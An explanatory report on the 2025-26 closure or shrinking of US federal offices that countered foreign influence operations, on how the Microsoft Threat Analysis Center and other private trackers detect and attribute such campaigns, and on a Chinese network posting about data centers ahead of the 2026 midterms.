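# The Microsoft Threat Analysis Center and the US Government's Retreat from Countering Foreign Influence

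## What the federal offices did and how they were closed or cut

The Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC) is a Microsoft team that tracks and publicly reports on governments' attempts to influence opinion and politics in other countries. Until 2025, several US government offices did similar work, with powers that no company has. Four of them closed or shrank between December 2024 and August 2025: the State Department's Global Engagement Center (GEC), the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force (FITF), the election team of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the Foreign Malign Influence Center (FMIC) in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's spy agencies. The second Trump administration and its allies said that these offices had censored Americans, served partisan ends, duplicated other agencies' work or cost too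 much. Critics answered that the cuts weakened the country's defenses ahead of the November 2026 midterm elections. Attention then moved to MTAC and other private trackers, meaning the companies, university teams and nonprofits that investigate such campaigns.

An influence operation is an effort by a foreign state or its agents to shape opinion or politics in another country, often while hiding where the effort comes from. Election interference is a covert attempt to disrupt voting or vote counting, for instance by locking up voter data or altering a tally. James Lindsay makes this distinction in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?*, after a conversation with Jessica Brandt, who directed FMIC during the 2024 election cycle. Influence operations against the United States are common and old. It is very hard to establish whether one has ever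 swung an election, because so much else affects how people vote. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) reports no evidence that a foreign government has ever affected US voting machines or the count. Some influence operations falsely claim that interference has happened, to make people distrust the result.

Federal offices did five kinds of work to counter foreign influence operations. They detected operations, attributed them by establishing who ran them and whether a state directed them, and warned the public or the target. They disrupted operations through prosecutions, seizures of web domains or hacking. They also supported state and local election officials with security tests, training and intelligence briefings to help them protect the vote.

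The US response to a Russian operation in 2024 shows how agencies combined the first four. CNN reported in January 2026 that at least two Russian companies had been publishing fake news stories that attacked American politicians who supported Ukraine. The stories were aimed at voters in six swing states. The FBI laid out the attribution in an affidavit, which stated that one of the companies had held "strategy meetings" with Kremlin officials. The Justice Department then announced that it had seized internet domains used in the campaign, which both warned the public and disrupted the operation. Weeks before the election, US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, targeted the companies' servers and key personnel. The companies still produced content through Election Day. One person briefed on the hacking said it had slowed them down, but that doesn't show whether it changed the campaign's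 effect on voters.

### The Global Engagement Center

The GEC had the broadest mandate of the four offices. It coordinated the government's response to propaganda from Russia, China and Iran, and elections were only part of that work. Its staff drew on US intelligence and shared their findings with the public and outside researchers. CNN reported that they published a large body of intelligence on Russian meddling before the 2024 election.

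Congress let the Global Engagement Center's mandate and funding lapse in December 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office. The State Department kept a smaller successor for countering foreign information manipulation, known as R/FIMI, which the new administration closed on April 16, 2025.

The main charge against the GEC was censorship, and one episode is documented well enough to test it. In 2026 Sarah Rogers, the under secretary of state for public diplomacy, gave a set of the center's old documents to an online commentator who posts as DataRepublican. Rogers argued that they proved the GEC had been "heavily involved" in "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election. The supposed proxy was the Election Integrity Partnership, a research project started by the Stanford Internet Observatory. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, by Renée DiResta, quotes Rogers and gives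 figures against her claim. DiResta helped run the partnership, so she is defending her own work, but her account can be checked because Representative Jim Jordan had released the documents three years earlier.

By DiResta's count, the GEC sent the partnership 15 relevant tips, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media. None of the tips included a request to remove anything. After looking into them, the researchers thought nine were worth raising with a platform. The platforms made their own decisions and ignored some of what the partnership sent.

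These documents lend little support to the charge of "censorship-by-proxy", which concerns the route a tip takes rather than its wording. The concern is serious: if a government office passes a tip to a private group, and the group passes it to a platform, even a polite tip might do what an order could not lawfully do. The question of when government contact with platforms becomes coercion has reached the Supreme Court. But the researchers set aside six of the 15 tips, so they were not simply relaying them, and foreign state media were the GEC's proper business. The charge would have to rest on the two remaining tips or on something outside this file. DataRepublican, who had every reason to find a scandal, called the documents "nothingburgers". Still, 15 tips in one election are a small part of what the center did, and they don't show whether the rest of its work was proper.

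### The FBI task force and the foreign-agent laws

The FBI set up FITF in 2017, a year after the scale of Russian hacking and propaganda surprised its agents. About 30 people worked there. They received intelligence about foreign spies' activity on Facebook and Twitter, passed it to those companies, and shared information with state and local officials. According to CyberScoop (2025), the bureau also used the task force, together with the foreign-agent laws, to build criminal cases. FITF therefore contributed to detection, attribution and disruption, and it gave many of its warnings privately to the companies whose services the operators were using.

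Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force on February 5, 2025, her first day in office. The order was on the fourth page of one of 14 policy memos, NBC Connecticut (2025) reported. According to the relevant paragraph, which FARA.us reproduces, the purpose was to free resources for "more pressing priorities" and to "end risks of further weaponization and abuses of prosecutorial discretion".

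In the same paragraph, Bondi limited criminal charges under two laws to conduct "similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign principal to register and disclose that work. Section 951 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to act in the United States as a foreign government's agent without notifying the attorney general. Bondi also told the FARA unit to concentrate on civil enforcement, regulation and public guidance.

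That limit may matter more than the loss of 30 posts. *Trump's DOJ Rolls Back Enforcement of the Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2025), by King & Spalding, a law firm that advises on these laws, explains why. Espionage takes information out of a country, whereas an influence operation puts information into it. Read literally, the memo could rule out criminal charges under either law for a covert propaganda campaign, even where agents can show who is paying for it. *Attorney General Announces Shift in Foreign Agents Registration Act Enforcement Priorities* (Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues, 2025) notes that the memo was also a sharp change, because only weeks before, the Justice Department had proposed rules that would have widened FARA's application.

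The charge of "weaponization" goes back to Trump's long resentment of the FBI's investigation of his 2016 campaign's contacts with Russia. In a planning document that CNN reviewed, his 2024 transition team complained of "meddling in US politics by US intelligence agencies" and proposed that the Justice Department and FBI rethink how they announce threats, including indictments of foreign hackers. Such announcements do pose a difficulty, because an official who says, weeks before a vote, that a foreign state favors one candidate is also saying something about that candidate, whatever the intention. That is an argument for strict rules on announcements, but FITF, which the first Trump administration had created, did most of its work out of public view.

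The FBI says its Counterintelligence Division and field offices still pursue foreign influence cases. A former senior counterintelligence official told CNN anonymously that the memo discourages any agent from taking up such a case, and that the country might learn of a new Russian operation only after the election. Outsiders cannot easily test either statement because there is no trace of investigations that were never opened.

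### CISA's election work

CISA, by contrast, helped protect election systems. The Department of Homeland Security designated these systems as critical infrastructure in 2017, after Russian cyberattacks, and Trump signed the law creating CISA the following year. CISA passed intelligence from the spy agencies and the military to state and local election offices. It also held classified briefings for their staff with the FBI, tested their systems for weaknesses and ran exercises with them. In each federal election from 2018 to 2024, it set up a war room where officials could share information quickly, and it updated reporters every few hours, according to the New York Times account quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

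The withdrawal began in February 2025, when Homeland Security put at least seven people who worked on foreign disinformation on leave, the Daily Herald reported. The agency then paused all its election security activities while it reviewed their funding and staffing, an official told the Associated Press in a story carried by Newsday. It also ended its part in the Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a voluntary program through which election offices shared information about cyber defenses. The administration later cut $10 million from two cybersecurity initiatives, one of them dedicated to helping election officials. About 1,000 employees left the agency, more than a third of its workforce. Most of them did not work on influence operations. The Brennan Center counts more than a dozen who monitored foreign disinformation in elections.

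The White House asked Congress for further cuts in fiscal year 2027. Nextgov's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* (2026) put the proposed program cuts at roughly $700 million, or about $360 million after transfers and other adjustments. AFCEA, working from the same budget justification, gives a net figure of more than $385 million. The proposal would leave CISA with a budget of $2.49 billion, cut 867 positions and eliminate its election security program. That program cost $40 million, according to the Office of Senator Alex Padilla's *Padilla Statement Blasting Trump Budget Cuts to Election Security*. That amount is less than 2 percent of CISA's proposed budget.

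Critics accused CISA of censorship too, and the accusation is better founded here than in the case of the 2020 tips. During Trump's first term, CISA flagged posts containing false information about voting to social media companies, as election officials of both parties had urged it to do. But false claims about polling hours or mail ballots come from Americans at least as readily as from foreign agents, so flagging them involves a federal agency in domestic speech. One can object to that on principle, but the objection does not apply to testing a county's voter database for security holes, which the 2025 pause also stopped.

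CISA maintains that it never stopped helping. It told CNN that it had issued 38 joint cybersecurity advisories since January 2025 and would keep election officials informed. In June 2025, a day after the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, pro-Iranian hackers broke into an Arizona election website and replaced candidates' photographs with a picture of Iran's supreme leader. CISA says it gave Arizona direct assistance, but Arizona officials say they no longer get the level of cooperation they used to. Both statements could be true if CISA now responds when a state calls but no longer reaches out first.

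Some costs have shifted from the federal government to the states. Minnesota expected to spend about $250,000 on private firms for penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a system to find its weak points, according to the Associated Press report *40 days to midterms, election officials say new US cyber plan comes* (ABC News, 2026). Maine's secretary of state, a Democrat, called contact with CISA "sporadic and irregular". But West Virginia's Republican secretary of state said that free reviews of the state's public websites had continued throughout. His office had also hired a departing CISA election adviser, which only a limited number of states can do.

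CISA published an election security plan on September 24, 2026, forty days before the vote and more than a month later than Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin had promised. The 13-page plan names no specific threat from Russia, China or Iran. Mullin said the agency had "returned to its core mission". The day before the election, the New York Times reported that CISA would be largely absent from election-day work.

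### The Foreign Malign Influence Center

FMIC, the newest of the four, had operated since 2022. Its analysts combined and assessed reports from across the spy agencies but collected no intelligence themselves. The center gave its assessments to policymakers and Congress, and in election years to the public. In the days before the 2024 vote, while AI-generated Russian videos claiming to show voter fraud were still circulating on X, the center turned intelligence about them into public statements. Microsoft's analysts also published election reports that year, but a statement from ODNI represented the judgment of the whole intelligence community.

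In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced a reorganization that would cut ODNI's workforce by more than 40 percent and, by her account, save hundreds of millions of dollars. The office had already lost over 500 people that year, roughly 30 percent of its staff. ODNI called FMIC "redundant" because other parts of the intelligence community did some of the same work, and said the center's core functions would move elsewhere in the office. Some news reports described this as a closure, others as a scaling back. Republicans who supported the move also argued that the center's work against foreign disinformation had suppressed conservative views.

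Redundancy is the easiest of the administration's reasons to test, because it implies that other offices will do the center's work. Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, told CNN he was confident that the agencies could still assess foreign operations and warn policymakers. He turned out to be largely right about assessment, but his assurance covered only warnings to policymakers, and the center had also warned voters. The Brennan Center objects that spreading the federal center's duties over several offices fragments them. General Timothy Haugh, who led Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA) until Trump fired him in April 2025, says that with fewer agencies working on foreign influence, the government has fewer ways to expose an operation or punish those behind it.

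### What remained in 2026

Lyngaas reported in *US cyber team hasn't been activated yet to protect midterm elections* that the intelligence agencies left foreign threats to US elections out of their annual threat assessment in March 2026, for the first time since Russia's 2016 operation. For each federal election, Cyber Command and the NSA form a joint unit, the Election Security Group, to run operations against foreign trolls and hackers. They formed the group for the 2022 midterms early that year, according to the NSA (2022). On April 28, 2026, General Joshua Rudd, the new chief of both organizations, told senators he did not know that one had been established yet. The NSA said only that it had named an election lead.

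By May, Gabbard had given two officials, Dave Mastro and James Cangialosi, joint charge of coordinating the spy agencies' work on election threats, according to The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats*. They told congressional aides that ODNI would keep to the existing procedure for notifying people of foreign interference. Cyber Command and the NSA also expected to bring back the Election Security Group. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was unimpressed and asked who would now tell local election officials about anything the analysts found. In June, Senate Democrats said they had received only one election briefing, according to The Straits Times' *Senate Democrats say they have been snubbed on election security briefings* (2026).

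It remains unclear whether the Election Security Group ever re-formed. On September 22, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo with three directives, none of which mentions the group. Caputo and Gibson (2026), in *Hegseth directs Defense Dept. to fight foreigners who "meddle" in U.S. elections*, list them: to give priority to keeping foreign actors out of US elections, to collect intelligence on foreign threats to the elections, and to counter cyber threats jointly with Homeland Security. The memo grew partly out of a July speech in which Trump accused China of interfering in the 2020 election, though the Chinese actions he cited amounted to legally acquiring voter rolls. ABC News' *Hegseth directs military cyber forces to use 'every authorized asset'* (2026) called the order routine, and the Biden administration had issued a similar one in 2022. David Becker, a former Justice Department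 lawyer who runs an election nonprofit, was more critical, saying in MPR News' *Hegseth says national security, military cyber forces will guard U.S. election systems* (2026) that so short a timeline "suggests this is just theater".

The clearest evidence that the intelligence agencies were still detecting foreign influence came in October, when they shared a classified assessment with Congress. Warner and Representative Jim Himes, his counterpart in the House, described it to reporters on October 21. They said Russia was trying to damage the Democratic Party and voters' confidence, China was running more targeted efforts, and Iran and North Korea were also active. *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms* (Matishak, 2026) reports that no country was trying to hack election systems or change votes. Both lawmakers also said their access had improved under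 Jay Clayton, who had replaced Gabbard by then (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*).

The agencies were still monitoring foreign influence and briefing Congress, but there was a bigger change in how the public was informed. In 2024 intelligence officials held regular briefings for reporters and described particular fake videos. Two years later voters heard about a secret document from two politicians of the party that Russia was said to be attacking, who were unlikely to persuade anyone who did not already trust them. Himes was also preparing for the possibility that Trump would make an unfounded claim of foreign meddling on Election Day. If that happened, Himes said, he could at least go on television and say that no briefing had supported the claim.

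Meanwhile, the State Department had begun looking for some of the skills it had let go. One of its contractors advertised for researchers to support Rogers's organization five days after Rogers released the GEC documents and shortly after X announced that it had found Chinese accounts posting about American data centers. The advertisement, which DiResta read with some bitterness, asked for people who could analyze foreign propaganda, map networks of bots, run open-source investigations and work with universities and civil society.

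## How the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center works

Microsoft had bought a team with much the same skills four years earlier. On June 14, 2022, Microsoft (2022) announced that it would acquire Miburo, a research firm specializing in detecting foreign influence operations, and it completed the purchase on July 1. According to Mackie (2022), Miburo's founder, Clint Watts, had a background in the military and the FBI, and the firm worked for governments as well as companies. Miburo was small, with 21 employees on LinkedIn according to MSSP Alert (2022), but its researchers could trace campaigns in 16 languages.

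Microsoft was already watching for hackers who targeted politicians. In September 2020, it disclosed that an Iranian group had tried and failed to log in to the accounts of Trump administration officials and campaign staff. The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Center (MSTIC) tracks such hackers. But a stolen document does political damage only once somebody spreads it, and Miburo's analysts had the knowledge of language and politics needed to follow that spread.

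They joined Customer Security and Trust, a Microsoft organization that Tom Burt then led. On the team's page, Microsoft describes MTAC as building on MSTIC's technical signals and adding geopolitical context. The page gives no headcount. The analysts come from universities, journalism, think tanks and government, and all speak at least one language besides English, according to Microsoft's *5 things you need to know about tracking today's nation-state threats*.

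### From a phishing email to a public report

MTAC's third report on the 2024 election, *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (2024), covers a case that readers can trace from the first signal to a criminal indictment. In June 2024, hackers used a former senior adviser's stolen email account to write to a high-ranking official on a presidential campaign. The email looked like a forwarded message, and its link passed through a domain the hackers controlled before opening the page it appeared to lead to. Days earlier, on June 13, the same group had tried and failed to log in to a former presidential candidate's account.

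Microsoft can see into private email accounts, which outside researchers cannot. It screens about 5 billion emails a day and processes more than 100 trillion security signals, according to its annual Digital Defense Report (Microsoft, 2025).

The August 2024 report also covered an Iranian operation that MTAC could study using public material, in which four websites posed as American news outlets. One, Nio Thinker, targeted liberals, while another, Savannah Time, claimed to be a conservative paper in Georgia. MTAC's analysts read the articles and the pages' code, and found signs that the operators were using AI tools to reword stories stolen from US publications.

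MTAC files such findings under an "actor", its term for a pattern of activity rather than a person. The pattern consists of the same techniques and infrastructure being used to send a consistent message to a particular audience. Microsoft names these actors after weather. "Sandstorm" marks a state hacking group from Iran, such as Mint Sandstorm, the group behind the email, which other researchers call Charming Kitten or APT35. "Flood" marks an influence operation from any country. Microsoft calls a group "Storm" followed by a four-digit number, as with the fake news network Storm-2035, until analysts reach "high confidence about the origin or identity of the actor".

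Microsoft may know which country a group comes from even if the group has only a Storm number. Its naming list, for example, gives Iran as the origin of Storm-2035. Analysts may also give a group a permanent name without knowing everything about it. Sefid Flood, an Iranian group that poses as activists, has a permanent name, but the August report lists its affiliation as "Unknown", meaning that MTAC could not tell which part of the Iranian state, if any, was behind it.

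Microsoft stated without qualification that the intelligence unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) runs Mint Sandstorm, but it was less certain about the group's motives. The failed login might have been related to the election, but Mint Sandstorm routinely targets senior officials, and Microsoft wrote that it would need more evidence to decide. It was equally unsure about a break-in by another Iranian group, Peach Sandstorm, which got into one county employee's account in a swing state while trying passwords on many accounts. The hackers went no further, but MTAC thought it "worth noting" that the county had made national news over a race-related controversy, hinting at a connection that nothing else in the report supports. Microsoft gave no percentage or defined scale of confidence for any of these judgments.

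Microsoft's accompanying post, *Iran targeting 2024 US election* (2024), says the company had notified the people targeted by the time it published. The post does not mention notifying any government. But a lawyer for Roger Stone, a longtime Republican operative, told The Independent that both Microsoft and the FBI had contacted Stone about an attempt to phish the Trump campaign through his email account.

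The report appeared on Friday, August 9, and named no victims. Nextgov's *Iran is accelerating US election influence operations, Microsoft research says* (2024) reported that a Microsoft spokesperson would not discuss the county either. A Harris campaign official told Fox Business that Microsoft had not notified the campaign of any such targeting. On Saturday the Trump campaign announced that it had been hacked and pointed to Microsoft's report, though CBS News noted that the campaign gave no specific evidence of Iran's involvement. According to Deseret News (2024), Trump wrote that Microsoft had told the campaign Iran had hacked "one of our many websites". Microsoft declined to connect its report to the hack, according to SC Media, but by the end of the weekend readers could guess the target with some confidence.

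By late October, US authorities had indicted three Iranians over the hack-and-leak operation against the Trump campaign, as Microsoft (2024) noted in its last report before the vote. The indictment supports Microsoft's judgment that Iranian hackers were targeting a presidential campaign, although it doesn't by itself show that they got in through the June email. Microsoft had meanwhile become less guarded in describing the operation. In its September report, *Russia leverages cyber proxies and Volga Flood assets in expansive influence efforts* (2024), it wrote that its August report had detailed hack-and-leak operations to undermine "the Republican campaign", but the August report had named no party and reported no leak of campaign material.

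Readers had to take most of the hacking story on trust. Microsoft published neither the email nor the domain behind its link, and it didn't explain how it knew that the IRGC was responsible. There are decent reasons to withhold such details, which can identify a victim or show hackers how they were detected. Microsoft was more open about the fake news sites. It named three of them, linked to an archived article that called Trump an "opioid-pilled elephant in the MAGA china shop", and cited earlier work on one site by the security firm Mandiant. It also admitted that it had seen no significant promotion of the sites on social media. A reader could confirm that the sites existed and what they published. But the sites were news because Microsoft said Iranians ran them, and its report gave no evidence of that.

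### Recognizing an operation by its habits

Analysts often attribute influence operations by recognizing a group's methods. Groups tend to keep using methods that work, so during the 2024 election MTAC's analysts could sometimes be quite sure within minutes who had made a piece of content.

Microsoft's *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (2024) describes how the Russian group Storm-1516 spreads false claims. First, a supposed whistleblower or citizen journalist makes the claim in a video, on a channel created for the purpose. A network of seemingly unrelated websites then covers it as news. Russian officials and sympathizers pass it on, and days or weeks later Americans are sharing it without knowing where it began. In September 2024, MTAC linked the group to a video in which an actor claimed that Kamala Harris had paralyzed a girl in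 a hit-and-run accident in 2011. A days-old website posing as a San Francisco news outlet had carried the video. CBS News had already shown that the story was false, but Microsoft was the first to connect it to Russia, according to The Kyiv Independent.

This kind of evidence is good for tying a new video to older ones but weaker for showing who is in charge. Microsoft's *Russian election interference efforts focus on the Harris-Walz campaign* (2024) relied on news reports that had identified Storm-1516 as a Kremlin-aligned troll farm. Imitation is also a problem, because somebody else can copy a group's habits once they are familiar enough to recognize in minutes and Microsoft has published a diagram of them.

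Government disclosures are one of the few outside checks on Microsoft's findings. In early September 2024, the Justice Department revealed that ANO Dialog, a Russian state organization, had a role in Doppelganger, an operation Microsoft calls Ruza Flood. Microsoft wrote that this confirmed connections it had already observed, and assessed that the operation's teams "almost certainly" worked at Dialog's direction. That is encouraging, but Microsoft's April and August reports had not mentioned Dialog, so readers had no earlier published finding to compare with the government's.

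MTAC's most ambitious attribution that year is harder to accept. It had seen all the Russian actors turn on the Democratic candidate in the last 90 days of three consecutive presidential races, and concluded that the top of the Kremlin had ordered this. That may well be true, but Joe Biden had just left the 2024 race, so every group that had been attacking him needed a new target at about the same time, with or without orders.

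### What the figures count

In April 2024 Microsoft reported that messages about Ukraine were coming from "at least 70 Russia-affiliated activity sets". Microsoft's post announcing the report, *Russian US election interference targets support for Ukraine after slow start*, called them "at least 70 Russian actors". The two may not be equivalent, since one actor could be behind several activity sets, and Microsoft neither listed the sets nor explained how it distinguished them. The figure also combines open propaganda with covert work. In August, MTAC reported that it had observed three Russian influence actors running campaigns aimed at the presidential election.

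MTAC puts little weight on the number of actors because it estimates that about 5 percent of them are responsible for 95 percent of the impact. Impact has three parts. Scale is how many people see or click on the content. Stakes are high when a politically sensitive topic comes out at a sensitive moment and reaches people who rely on that information. Stickiness is how long the content lasts, including how often people rework it or carry it from one platform to another. Microsoft's explanation includes neither a formula for combining the three nor the data behind the 5 percent. More importantly, none of the three parts measures whether anyone changed their mind or their vote. A fake video could score highly on all three even if everyone who shared it had decided how to vote months before.

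The best-known figure on AI comes from the 2025 Digital Defense Report. Zhou (2025) reported that Microsoft had identified more than 200 instances of AI-generated content from state adversaries in July 2025, more than four times as many as in July 2024 and more than ten times as many as in July 2023. Other news accounts disagree on the growth since July 2024. The report shows the data only in a chart, without monthly totals or a growth multiple, so readers can't use it to settle the disagreement.

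According to the chart's labels, each unit is an "assessed AI content sample" that Microsoft has attributed to a state adversary's group, dated by when it went up on a media platform. So the chart includes a fake only if analysts found it, examined it and decided who was behind it. A steep rise could mean that states were making far more AI content, that Microsoft was looking harder, or both. The chart also counts every sample equally, regardless of how many people saw it. In October 2024, MTAC found that most of the latest Russian videos attacking the Democratic ticket had received minimal engagement, while one about Tim Walz, the vice-presidential nominee, passed 5 million views on X within a day.

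AI gave these campaigns little apparent advantage in 2024. That year, MTAC found that AI content from foreign states had rarely spread widely and had deceived a real audience in only a few cases. Fake news stories with a stolen media logo drew several times more views than any fully synthetic video it had assessed. Adding a small fabrication to real material, such as fake audio over authentic footage, worked better, particularly when people came across it in private, where no one else was around to point out the flaws.

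Tools for making video and audio have improved enormously since then, so those findings may no longer hold. By October 2025 Microsoft was writing that AI had made influence operations "more effective". It described cloned news anchors, attempts to plant propaganda in the data that AI models learn from, and "AI-first" groups that try to wear audiences down with volume. As evidence it offered average scores, on scales from 0 to 10, for the impact and sophistication of Chinese, Iranian and Russian content, but not the individual scores or the views behind them. If volume is now the strategy, the number of samples that analysts have had time to assess will become an increasingly poor measure of how much content exists.

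### Reports since January 2025

MTAC published often in 2024. According to Microsoft's lists of its posts, in February it wrote about Iran's operations against Israel, in April about China and then the US election, and in June about the Paris Olympics. Three more election reports followed in August, September and October. The election series had begun in November 2023, a year before the vote.

There is much less public evidence of MTAC's work after October 2024. In March 2026, the newest report listed on its page was still from that month. By the same stage before the 2024 election, MTAC's first report on that election had been out for four months. MTAC did write the page on AI in the 2025 Digital Defense Report. The March list also doesn't cover what Microsoft published between then and the November midterms. No MTAC report on the 2026 elections has turned up, but one may exist. Even if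 none does, the analysts may have kept working, since the list would not include private notices to targets or intelligence shared with governments.

Microsoft's deputy chief information security officer introduced the next Digital Defense Report on October 1, 2026, about a month before the midterms (Cox (2026), in *Insights from the 2026 Microsoft Digital Defense Report*). The 2025 edition had a heading for AI in influence operations. The contents list in Microsoft (2026) has no heading for influence operations, although the subject could come up under "Nation-state and geopolitical threats". None of the ten takeaways in the summary of Microsoft (2026) covers it either. The closest is a warning that AI-generated content is making people easier to manipulate and less confident in legitimate sources. The takeaways focus instead on stolen identities, attacks on AI systems and compromised software,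 which is natural in a report for people who defend corporate networks.

It is also unclear who runs MTAC now. Watts was its general manager in September 2024, at the time of an interview with Fortune (2024) about the Harris videos, but no later confirmation has turned up. No public record has turned up showing whether Microsoft's 2026 security layoffs affected the team. Customer Security and Trust, the organization that Miburo joined, still existed in October 2026, when one of its vice presidents, Mike Yeh, co-wrote the opening statement of that month's Digital Defense Report.

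## What private trackers could and could not replace

MTAC was publishing fewer public reports by 2026, but it was never the only private tracker. OpenAI and X investigate accounts on their own services. Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, the research companies Graphika and Alethea, and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank, look for influence operations from outside the platforms. Together, they can do much of the detection and public warning that federal offices used to do. Attribution is harder for them, and they can offer little to a county election office.

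| Function | What private trackers can do | What the government has and they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | See accounts, payments and AI prompts on their own services; search public posts | Intercepted communications |
| Attribution | Recognize a group's methods; sometimes identify a likely contractor | Spies, intercepts and the power to demand bank records |
| Public warning | Publish when they choose to | Official procedures for notifying targets |
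| Disruption | Ban accounts | Powers to seize domains, prosecute people and hack servers |
| Election support | Test systems for a fee; offer research and advice | Classified intelligence; free testing nationwide |

A company is best placed to detect a campaign on its own service. It can see where users log in, which devices they use and who pays for an account. An AI company can also see what users ask its model to write. But OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that "threat activity is seldom limited to one platform." Outside researchers can follow a campaign across platforms, but only through its public posts. An intelligence agency that intercepts the operators' messages may learn of their plans before they post anything.

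Login data can place a network in China without showing who runs it or whether the state directs it. Attribution often depends on tracing money. Bond (2024) reported that in September 2024 the Justice Department accused the Russian state broadcaster RT of funneling nearly $10 million to pro-Trump American influencers. The influencers said they hadn't known the money was Russian. If that is true, a researcher could hardly have learned it from their posts.

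Private trackers can warn the public as quickly as an agency can, but they have no duty to do so. On the eve of the 2024 election, federal agencies jointly debunked two Russian fabrications and said such material could incite violence against election officials (Cassidy and Swenson, 2024, *Russia and Iran ramping up influence campaigns targeting U.S. voters*). Private warnings can be harder to obtain. *Save the Date for Spamouflage* (Fulde-Hardy, 2026) describes a Chinese state-linked operation that spread doctored flyers to disrupt events critical of China. Graphika offers the full report for free, but readers must fill in a form and agree to receive its messages. The form is a small obstacle, but the activists who organize such events may never hear that the report exists.

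Companies disrupt operations mainly through takedowns, in which a platform removes a network of accounts for breaking its rules, usually those against fake identities. The operators can then open new accounts or move elsewhere. The government can act against more than a platform's accounts. In Doppelganger's case, the Justice Department seized 32 web domains, according to the Atlantic Council (2024). But government action doesn't always stop an operation either.

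Election support is the hardest function to replace. States can hire firms to test their systems, as Minnesota planned to, and some nonprofits have tried to help. In November 2025 the Center for Democracy & Technology said in its newsletter that it was working with election experts to identify the security gaps CISA had left. As an example of helping to fill them, it cited a review of whether voters with disabilities could use election websites. The review is worthwhile, but it doesn't protect a voter database from hackers, and no nonprofit can brief a county clerk on classified intelligence.

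### The Chinese network that posted about data centers

Three organizations investigated what appears to be a single Chinese network in 2026, and each had different evidence. The network posted about the cost of electricity. PJM, which runs the power grid across much of the eastern United States, holds auctions to secure enough generating capacity for future years. Prices have risen, and the posts blamed AI data centers for passing the cost on to households.

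OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) made the network public. OpenAI had banned ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote in Simplified Chinese and hid their location, since the company doesn't offer its models in China. The users asked for short English comments written as if by Americans from various backgrounds, and for comic strips about the auctions based on a real regional newspaper's reporting. Fake accounts then posted the results on X alongside links to genuine news stories. The same users asked for insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, but the model refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks.

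The users also asked ChatGPT to edit their work reports. One report explained how to build believable personas on Facebook, keep backup accounts and prevent the platform from noticing that the accounts were coordinated. A spy agency would normally have to steal or intercept such a document, but the users had given it to an American company. OpenAI concluded that the users were likely a social media team at a private Chinese technology company working for provincial-level government clients. OpenAI did not name the company or its clients.

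OpenAI learned less about who was behind a second group, which criticized US tariffs and technology policy. The group's users wrote in terms common in China's public security system, and one called the accounts they controlled a "water army", Chinese slang for a crowd of coordinated commenters. But OpenAI could not establish which institution the users worked for.

OpenAI published its report on June 10. On August 27, X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Some 200 of them were posting about American AI and energy policy in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate", as quoted in Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). X had the most complete evidence, since it could see every post, login and view on its service, but it published very little. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* lists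 what X left out: who the operators were, what tied them to China, how many people they reached and what the other accounts were doing.

Darren Linvill, who co-directs Clemson's Media Forensics Hub, had been looking for Chinese activity on this subject. "We haven't found much," he said in Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), which came out on the same day as OpenAI's report. After X's announcement, Linvill noticed an obscure hashtag, "capacityauction", in the screenshots X had released and searched for it in a Clemson archive of data from suspended X accounts.

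The search returned 90 posts, all from January. At least 59 of the accounts had received no engagement, and each had posted two or three times before X suspended it. These figures come from TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*, which drew on Business Insider's reporting. Some of the posts in X's announcement had also appeared in OpenAI's report, and Linvill called the two discoveries "very, very clearly connected".

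If those 90 posts are typical, X caught the accounts early but didn't announce it until about seven months after they had posted. DiResta finds the gap of nearly three months between the two companies' announcements remarkable, because platforms used to talk to each other about such networks. OpenAI's report doesn't mention passing anything to X, but the companies could still have spoken privately despite the gap. The delay probably did little harm here, since the accounts Linvill found had stopped posting long before June, but it would have mattered more if the network had still been active. Outside researchers could also have started sooner, because OpenAI had printed the same hashtag in its June report.

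OpenAI's evidence points to a contractor with government clients, but it does not show who chose data centers as a subject. A provincial office may have ordered the posts, or the contractor may have picked a topic it expected the client to like. Linvill said that "no real humans saw these posts about data centers". That fits the posts in the search results, but the search could not find posts without the hashtag, and 59 accounts are less than a third of the 200 that X counted. An archive of X accounts also can't show whether the operators carried out their plans for Facebook.

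The House Energy and Commerce Committee had already asked the FBI and White House advisers in June to brief it on alleged Chinese, Russian and Iranian propaganda against data centers.

### Why finding an operation does not show that it had an effect

In early August, 61 percent of Americans opposed building new data centers in their area, up 12 percentage points since February and March, according to a University of Pennsylvania survey cited by Axios. The posts that Linvill found do not appear to explain the rise, because they came before the earlier survey and there is no sign that they had an audience. DiResta complained that politicians were already treating the 200 accounts as if they were the whole bot farm of 200,000. Texas Governor Greg Abbott, who froze data center construction in August, said he made the decision after listening to constituents and that it had nothing to do with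 China.

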